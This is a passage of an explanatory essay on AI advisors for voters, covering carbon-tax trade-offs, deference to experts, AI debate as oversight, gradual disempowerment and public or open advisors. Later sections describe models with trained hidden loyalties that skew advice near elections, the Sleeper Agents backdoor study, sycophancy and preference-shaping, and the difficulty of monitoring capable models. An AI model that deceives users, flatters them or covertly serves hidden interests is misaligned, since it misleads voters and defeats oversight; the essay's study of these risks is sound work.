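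| How the government returns the money | Lower-income household | Higher-income household |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | Gains $450 | Loses $450 |
| Tax cuts in proportion to income | Loses $326 | Gains $326 |

Both plans put the same price on emissions, so they should reduce emissions by about the same amount. Economists could argue about which plan does more for growth, but someone also has to decide who should be better off, and the goal of cutting emissions "as cheaply as possible" doesn't determine that.

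Even the $50 figure depends partly on values. To set the tax, the advisor has to compare costs today with climate damage in the distant future. If it discounts future damage by 1% a year, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as about $370 today. At 3%, it counts as about $52. Interest rates give some guidance, but how much weight to give people not yet born is a moral question, and the answer can make the recommended tax several times higher or lower.

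Prison sentences raise a different problem. Citizens might ask for fewer burglaries, and the advisor might find that the best use of the money is to add three years to the sentences of burglars under 25, because they reoffend most. A man of 40 who committed the same burglary would then go home three years earlier. Many people who wanted fewer burglaries would reject this policy because they think equal crimes deserve equal punishment. Others believe burglars deserve prison even if it prevents nothing, so they don't see the sentence as merely a means of reducing burglary.

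A defender of the division can fairly reply that aims include trade-offs and limits, so citizens could have asked for fewer burglaries without unequal sentences. But few people would have thought to rule out longer sentences for the young until somebody proposed them. People often discover what they care about by seeing what a goal would require, so a single vote on aims can't settle those trade-offs and limits in advance.

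The division works better if citizens and the advisor go back and forth. Citizens state an aim, the advisor returns several ways to reach it and says who gains and loses under each, and citizens can then revise the aim. The advisor still has power over which options citizens see. The process also takes more time than delegating the means entirely, so it makes sense mainly for choices that people would argue about.

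Lazar and Pascal, by contrast, fear that a government which lets AGI carry out its tasks because it does them better will be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and finally to let it set society's priorities. This could happen without any formal transfer of power. In the carbon tax example, an official who accepts the advisor's 3% discount rate because it came with the model has let the advisor decide how much future people count.

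### When is it reasonable to defer?

People defer to experts all the time, accepting a judgement without checking the reasons for it. A patient can do this sensibly without understanding chemistry. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested tests a layperson can use to choose between experts, including their track records, their arguments, agreement from other experts and signs of bias. An AI advisor can meet some of these tests better than a human one.

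AI forecasters can build a track record quickly. They can answer hundreds of questions in a season, and developers can also test them on past events using a snapshot of old data. But a record applies only to similar questions. Predicting oil prices well four months ahead gives people little reason to trust an advisor about what a sentencing law will do in 20 years. Even a direct comparison can be inconclusive, as Metaculus's was in spring 2026 after 99 shared questions.

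Good reasons let a person check part of an answer. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. After about five minutes of reading web pages, it gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons included 50 years of failed vaccine work and the project's own schedule, in which a product would go on sale in five to seven years at the earliest. A reader can look up both. The answer also described the goal as extraordinarily difficult "without transformative AI acceleration", so a reader who expects rapid AI progress knows where to disagree. But readers can't check why these reasons lead to 7% instead of 15%.

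Rival advisors help when they expose each other's mistakes. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, and includes the AI systems' reasons. A similar comparison for ballot measures would be more useful to voters than a single recommendation. But AI forecasters usually run on the same few frontier models, so their agreement can reflect a shared error. More advisors also aren't always better. In Metaculus's summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while the best ten nearly matched them.

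An advisor should also have no stake in what people decide. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been quickest to buy AI forecasts. Mantic gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation in its industry may develop. A company that bets on its own forecasts has a useful stake in being right, because it loses money when they are wrong, but a stake in the result is harmful. An energy investor shouldn't be the only source of advice on a carbon tax, and a chatbot's maker has an obvious interest in a ballot measure on regulating AI.

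### What happens as the gap grows

All four checks become harder to use as the gap in ability between advisors and people grows. People can score an oil price forecast however capable the forecaster is, because the price becomes public. They can't easily score a plan to redesign the pension system if its benefits are decades away and nobody can work out what the alternatives would have done. So even when a system has an excellent record on questions people can check, they may not know how well it does on the questions where they most need its help.

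An advisor's reasons also become harder to assess. A person may understand a simplified explanation that omits the most important step, and she may find it persuasive because the system is good at explaining. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and says these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that would also bind its rivals, but its admission about monitoring is credible because it reflects badly on its own products.

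Christiano's division of labour faces the same difficulty. In human societies, journalists, party researchers and union economists understand enough of the specialists' work to question it and explain it to others, so ordinary voters can trust the process without understanding every part. If no person understood the advisor's work, no person could question it or explain it to voters.

Having several advisors wouldn't fully solve this, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. When the advisors disagree, a voter may be unable to tell which is right. A hidden interest would also be harder to find if an advisor served it through many small choices of emphasis that each looked reasonable.

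Even good checks fail if people stop using them. Lazar and Pascal cite decades of work on automation in which people who were meant to supervise a machine failed at critical moments. A voter who has checked her advisor 50 times and found nothing wrong has little reason to check again. Lazar and Pascal also reject having some AI systems control the others, since people would have to supervise those too. Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes a more hopeful proposal from the AI researcher Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI monitoring to help people stay in control. But Barak thinks the current path doesn't lead to that outcome, and Zvi argues that AI companies have no stable plan for avoiding handing control to AI.

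### What debate between AI systems might restore

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way for people to judge advisors more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judges which made the better case. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to point out the other's errors. The method depends on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

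Suppose two AI systems are debating whether a carbon tax would raise grocery prices by more than 2%. One says yes, relying on a long economic model that no voter could check. The other disputes a single step, the share of a supermarket's costs that goes on fuel. The judge can look up that share without understanding the whole model, and if the first system got it badly wrong, its argument no longer supports its conclusion. Checking a few disputed points can in principle replace checking the entire argument.

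Early experiments give this some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read, while two models that could read them argued for different answers. People were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. The models could quote passages, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so people had evidence they could trust.

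Other tests are less encouraging. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after listening to a single advisor who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

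The researchers knew the correct answer to all these questions. Many policy disputes have no answer that anyone can look up, and two systems trained on the same mistaken research may never challenge it. Debate could restore some of people's ability to check reasons, especially about facts, but it wouldn't create a track record for predictions about the distant future or settle how much the judge should care about people who aren't born yet.

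### Advice about values

An AI advisor can't build a track record on questions of value as it can on forecasts, because no later event will prove its advice right or wrong. A voter who is told that a tax will add 40 cents to a gallon of petrol can check the price after the tax takes effect, but she has no such check on the claim that future people matter as much as living ones. Agreement between advisors is also weak evidence that they are right about values, since they may have learned the same moral views from similar text and training.

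Some philosophers also see a problem with taking moral views on trust, even from a reliable source. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people should aim to understand why something is right, and that taking someone's word for it doesn't give them this understanding. Few people would be troubled by a neighbour who trusts her doctor about blood pressure, but if she supported longer prison sentences only on an app's advice that they were just, she would seem to lack this moral understanding, even if the advice was correct.

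An advisor can still be useful without supplying the conclusion. Our Texan might believe that people who commit the same crime deserve the same punishment, and also favour longer sentences for burglars who are likely to reoffend. The advisor can point out that these views conflict and describe a case where they would lead to different sentences. It can also explain how a victim and a prisoner might each see that case, but she still has to decide which view to give up.

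But an advisor can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Under the congruence formula from voting advice, a voter's match improves if the advisor finds a party closer to her views, but it improves just as much if the conversation moves her views towards the party. In the earlier example with two invented parties, party B was the better match when every issue counted equally, at a distance of 4. If talking to the advisor moves the voter from 8 to 5 on immigration, party A becomes the better match, at a distance of only 3, though neither party has changed its policies.

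This could happen without anyone planning it. Training on people's ratings already encourages sycophancy, as Summerfield and colleagues point out. A system trained on users' satisfaction over months could also learn to make their tastes simpler or more predictable, because that would make them easier to please. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this worry about social media algorithms in *Human Compatible* (2019). Asking users whether they are happy with the advice wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would judge it by preferences the system had helped to create.

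Preventing all such change would be a mistake, because teachers, friends and public hearings also change what people want, often for the better. A fairer test is whether the voter would accept the change if she knew what had caused it. She would have good reason to reconsider how much she cares about jobs if she learned that a tax would close the local refinery, but not if the advisor mentioned the refinery in every answer because its owner had paid for this. Her approval isn't enough evidence on its own, since the advisor may have influenced that too. Researchers could also record people's priorities before they start using an advisor and compare their later views with those of similar people who didn't use one.

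People would still disagree even if their advisors passed this test. Two neighbours could know exactly what a carbon tax would do to their bills, the refinery and the climate in 2100. One might still think the poorest households should come out ahead, and the other that people should keep what they earn. Neither has made a mistake that better information would correct. They have to live under the same tax law, so someone has to choose between their views. If they vote on it, each has the same say, and the one who loses can try again at the next election.

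## Would well-advised voters keep their power after AGI?

The losers of a vote can try again only if there is another election, and winning is worth something only if officials carry out the result. Much of Scott Alexander's hope for the time after AGI depends on both. At the end of the essay about his own ballot, in Astral Codex Ten, he names dictatorship, inequality and surveillance as risks of that time. He writes that a lot of his hope for a good outcome rests on people using AI advisors to make better political decisions, and that they should start soon. He doesn't explain how better decisions would protect them, but the reasoning probably goes like this:

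1. Advisors show citizens which policies and officials are likely to harm them.
2. Enough citizens believe the advice and vote accordingly.
3. Officials who lose give up power, and the winners change course.

Exposing a bad policy takes evidence as well as intelligence. An advisor could find a clause about phone records on page 900 of a public bill, but it can't read a secret government order, so somebody still has to leak or report it. To act on the advice, voters need a candidate who offers something different. If both candidates for governor support the clause, knowing about it doesn't help our Texan choose. And for the result to count, election officials, judges and police have to obey the law even if a losing leader tells them not to.

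Advisors therefore look most useful against inequality, because voters can compare tax plans and elect the candidate with the better one. They are least useful against an existing dictatorship, because a dictator doesn't have to win a fair vote. To prevent a dictatorship, advisors have to help early, for instance by warning voters about a candidate who plans to replace the election officials.

There is some evidence from a working democracy that informing voters changes how their representatives behave. Andy Hall cites a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg on newspaper coverage of American politicians. Where newspapers covered politicians more, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and their legislators worked harder. But those legislators needed votes to keep their jobs, so the study can't show how a government would behave if it needed voters less.

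### Hall's plan for "political superintelligence"

Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed plan for making something like Alexander's hope come true. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand what is happening, weigh trade-offs and contest power, not a machine that solves politics. He accepts that intelligence can't settle conflicts over values. He compares AI to the printing press, which made information easier to get, but warns that AI is far more centralised. A company can change a model remotely at any time, which no printer could do to a book after selling it.

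His plan has information, representation and governance layers. For the information layer, he wants researchers to test how models handle thousands of political topics, and to use forecasts of world events as a hard test of political reasoning. He also wants new ways to pay news organisations for letting AI read their work, which would help with the problem he and Miyazaki found in Japan.

To improve representation, he wants every citizen to have a delegate that keeps working between elections. It could follow school board meetings and flag decisions that affect her, apply for benefits she hasn't claimed, comment on proposed regulations and track what her representatives do. Most of this is monitoring and paperwork, so she could delegate it without giving up her vote. Monitoring officials between elections would also fix a weakness in Alexander's picture, since an official who faces the voters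 every four years has plenty of time to act unobserved.

Hall's experiments suggest that reliable AI delegates are some way off. When he and his colleagues gave AI agents repetitive, grinding work, the agents were more likely to start voicing Marxist-style grievances. Hall claims only that an agent's stated values can drift while it works, not that the agents were rebelling. In another experiment, an AI system matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes to a proposal's wording easily reversed the system's recommendations.

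The governance layer concerns the AI companies. Several have published principles for their models, but Hall calls these documents memos from enlightened leaders, because the company that writes them also interprets and enforces them and can rewrite them at any time. He suggests a kind of constitutional convention, where companies, researchers, civil society and governments would negotiate binding limits. A company could also agree to let outside reviewers halt its work if its competitors do the same, as states do in arms control. He would also test AI legislatures on a small scale. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they got almost nothing done and expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000.

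Hall considers this layer the most speculative, because companies rarely give up power unless they have to. Government threats, competition and public pressure could each push them to, but he thinks none is strong enough now. He has a financial interest in the industry as a paid adviser to Meta, the investment firm a16z crypto and Forum AI, which tested chatbots before the midterms. His plan has much less on the risk that governments might stop needing their citizens than on the risk that companies might betray their users.

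### Too much state, or too little

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) looks more closely at governments. It starts from an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses its opponents, while one that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order, provide services or protect anyone's rights.

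AGI could make a state despotic by making it cheap to watch people. Police usually look through camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but AI could analyse footage from every camera all the time. The government could then enforce laws that people break harmlessly every day. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Traffic officers often ignore this, but regulators could see every case in the software and didn't allow it. If a government could catch every small offence, it could also pick which critics to punish for them.

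The opposite could happen if private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do. They could hide money in structures that no tax inspector can follow, or use AI to organise an insurrection. Even ordinary advisors might weaken the state. If everyone's advisor finds a legal way to avoid the same tax, each person saves some money, but the state can't pay for the schools they voted for.

Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, human officials who oversee the AI systems in their agencies, and new ways for large numbers of citizens to deliberate and give feedback. They also warn that if only a few people control AI, it can destroy a free society even when it does exactly what they want.

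### Would governments still need their citizens?

A society needs some strength of its own to stay in the corridor, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove much of that strength. Citizens influence a state through elections, but also because the state can't function without them. It needs them to work in the economy and the civil service, pay taxes, and be willing to serve as soldiers and police. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI takes over this work, people could keep their votes but lose much of what makes governments respect them.

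Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. A protest in which people cut both by a quarter costs the government $20 billion. If AI companies later pay $80 billion and people only $20 billion, the same protest costs $5 billion, and ministers may decide to wait it out. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

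Soldiers matter for a similar reason. Troops may refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd, perhaps because their relatives are in it. Autonomous weapons would remove that reason to refuse, and AI surveillance might find the organisers before a crowd could form. One reader's comment on the LessWrong post *the technology of liberalism* attributes democracy to how easy it was to teach a peasant to shoot a knight.

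This could happen without a coup or a rebellious AI system. Agencies would adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, and armies would adopt it because their rivals had. Elections could continue, and public services might improve. But ministers would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Ignoring the public would have fewer and fewer consequences for them. Our Texan's advisor might correctly identify the official who had betrayed her, and she and 60% of the voters might remove him, but his successor could still have the same incentives.

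Some good advice could make the problem worse. If AI took most jobs, an honest advisor might recommend a generous basic income, and most voters would be better off with one. But people who used to fund the state would then live on its payments, which would give the state power over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economic remedy makes people depend more on the government continuing to care about them.

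Some cases don't fit the argument neatly. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway has earned huge sums from oil for decades and is still a democracy. Votes can evidently have some power of their own where officials and judges are used to obeying them. Still, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway needs its people to run nearly everything besides the oil. No state has yet been able to do without its citizens, so nobody knows how long officials and judges would keep obeying votes in one that could.

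*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalls, or if machines remain poor at police work and nursing, states will need people for longer. That would delay the problem, but it wouldn't show that votes can keep their force once states no longer need people.

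*Liberalism Forever* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of history. Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation, including falling wages and concentrated power, and predicted a crisis. The essay argues that he was wrong because the liberal institutions that helped produce industry also steered countries away from the worst outcomes. But the workers who benefited could strike, and governments needed them in factories and armies. Bullock and colleagues describe social security and collective bargaining as concessions that democracies made once industrial work had made mass movements possible. The record of liberal institutions is encouraging, but ordinary people at the time had bargaining power that AI might remove.

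### Could advisors give the warning in time?

The best defence of Alexander's hope is that citizens still have this power today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between losing influence and permanently losing every realistic way to restore it, and argues that dependence on AI needn't lead to disempowerment. While people still pay most of the taxes and staff the army, they can use their votes to win protections that will matter when they have less bargaining power, and advisors could help them see that they need to do so.

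Kulveit and colleagues' own remedies include AI delegates and better forecasting tools. They also suggest signs to monitor, such as how complex laws have become, how much AI systems do in policy and policing, and whether democratic processes still affect what happens. An advisor could make these signs useful to voters, for example by telling our Texan that AI companies' share of state revenue had doubled in three years and that one candidate wanted drones to replace the officers who police demonstrations.

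Hall expects people to notice some of the change without help. *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) reports his warning of "jobless prosperity", in which huge job losses during an economic boom lead to a populist backlash. Advisors could help an angry public choose demands that would work. A slow loss of political power would be much harder to notice if monthly payments kept arriving and services were good.

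Voters who did notice could demand that people approve every arrest and every use of force, or that citizens own shares in AI companies and receive the income by right. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight and raising taxes on AI revenue, but they see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that limits AI alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

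Even people who agree on what to do may not act if they think nobody else will. Suppose a strike needs two million people to succeed, and everyone would join if they were sure of that number. Advisors could collect pledges that take effect only when the total reaches two million. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make such binding commitments easier, which could do more for citizens' power than advice about candidates. But a government trying to stop the strike would want the names of those who pledged, so pledging would be safe only if the government couldn't get them from the advisors.

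### Whose side is the advisor on?

Most people's AI agents run on models that a company owns and can alter. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told her agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. The agent might do as she asked, or it might write a weak complaint, and she would have trouble telling the difference.

A government that controlled the advisor could also make it leave out criticism, and could learn from people's questions who was unhappy. An advisor that obeyed only its user would protect her best, but it would also help a user who wanted to intimidate voters. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may justify limits on who can use the most powerful tools for coordinating people. Whoever set those limits would have some power over which movements could organise.

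Users can at least allow for control they know about. A model has a hidden loyalty if somebody has trained it to secretly serve their interests while appearing to serve the user. A company's leaders, a government agency or one employee with the right access could do this. The model might give excellent advice for years and skew it only in the last week of a close election, or when voters were deciding how to regulate its maker. An auditor would probably miss this unless the test happened to recreate those conditions.

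Such behaviour can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the result isn't evidence that any chatbot has a hidden loyalty, but it means that a company that suspected one couldn't count on ordinary training to fix it.

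A model's good behaviour is therefore a weak guarantee for a whole electorate. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that no model's personality, however good, can replace the democratic process. It attributes the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents, and calls for people to distribute power over AI through how they build and deploy it.

### When the other side has advisors too

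Rich people and organisations will probably have better advisors than everyone else, just as paying users already have better ones than free users. In politics, an advisor's usefulness depends partly on how good the other side's advisors are. A lobbying firm that spends $10 million on having AI study a tax bill may find loopholes that a free chatbot misses, even if that chatbot is better than any human expert today.

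Citizens do have the advantage that a single good analysis can serve all of them. A million people could pay a dollar each for a thorough study of a bill, and everyone's advisor could read it. Sharing works less well against private persuasion, because a campaign can send every voter a different message and no outside analyst will see them all. Anthropic research that Hall cites also suggests that experienced users would keep an advantage over newer ones even if everyone had the same model.

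Campaigns already write for chatbots, and officials could do the same. If small changes in wording can flip an AI system's recommendation on a shareholder vote, a government could test a thousand versions of a ballot question on the most popular advisors and print the one that drew the most favorable recommendations. Citizens' advisors would need to compare the question with the law behind it, and the government could make that law very long. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could make complicated rules manageable, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people might then be unable to understand the law without AI.

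The contest could change how officials treat the public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents could speak for people in lawmaking they can't follow themselves. This would help groups such as tenants, who rarely have a lobbyist. But if an agency that used to receive 500 comments on a regulation received five million, it would need AI to read them, and officials could learn little about how much people cared from comments that took no effort to send. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a worse outcome, in which people's electronic representatives stop cooperating with automated government systems, and citizens and the state become adversaries who no longer try to justify themselves to each other.

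Public institutions have powers that even a clever advisor can't give a voter, such as a court's power to order a ministry to hand over documents. *liberty by design up to speed version* proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to expand their oversight while people stay in charge. It recommends designing government on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, which is sensible even if every voter has good advice.

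### Public, open and user-owned advisors

People have proposed several ways to make advisors less dependent on the companies that build them:

| Proposal | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A public body builds the advisor | Investors don't set its priorities | The government that funds it may interfere |
| Anyone can download and run the model | No company can secretly change a user's copy | A hidden loyalty could be in every copy |
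| The advisor has a legal duty to its user | A company can't lawfully put itself first | Users may be unable to prove a violation |

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal argue for a strong public counterpart to private AI research. They distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company can ask the public for its views, but it still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, and investors who have put in billions will expect their interests to come first. Lazar and Pascal think a public option would need about ten times the commitment and ambition behind the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power. It would also need the independence of a good public broadcaster. Without that independence, citizens in the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear would rely on the state for advice about how to resist it.

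Our Texan's library could run an open model as an advisor for the whole town, and no company could withdraw it before an election. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of a handbook, describes a similar idea from Nardelli and colleagues, who want communities to govern AI as a shared resource and use it to set goals and judge results. But the most capable models cost a lot to run, and governments may not allow anyone to publish them. If she runs a model at home, the company can't see her questions, but a government willing to use force could still make her reveal them.

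Hall prefers something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technology that would expose violations. For example, a tamper-proof record could show which model and instructions produced an answer. That would reveal a company's secret instruction to favour one candidate, but not a loyalty trained into the model itself.

The three approaches could be combined. A public laboratory could train an open model, and several independent organisations could run it under a legal duty to their users. No single body would then control all three of the training, the instructions and the records of what people had asked. Companies and governments would each lose some control, so citizens would have the best chance of getting this arrangement while companies and governments still depend on their work, taxes and votes.
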